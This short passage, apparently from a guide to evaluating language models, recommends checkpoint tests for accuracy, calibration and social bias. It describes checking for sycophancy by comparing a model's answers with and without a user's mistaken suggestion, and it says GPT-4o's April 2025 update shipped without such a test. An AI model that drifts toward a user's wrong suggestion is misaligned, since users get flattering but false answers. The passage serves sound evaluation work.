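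Accuracy, calibration and bias need their own tests, because a preferred answer can be wrong, overconfident or unfair. At each checkpoint, a developer can ask the model questions with known answers, once on their own and once with a user's mistaken suggestion, and record accuracy and calibration error. The first version would show any general loss of accuracy, and the second would show any rise in sycophancy. OpenAI launched its April 2025 update to GPT-4o without such a test for sycophancy.

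Tests for social bias should report results for each type of stereotype separately, include statements that contradict stereotypes, and compare the model's answers to the same request in different dialects.
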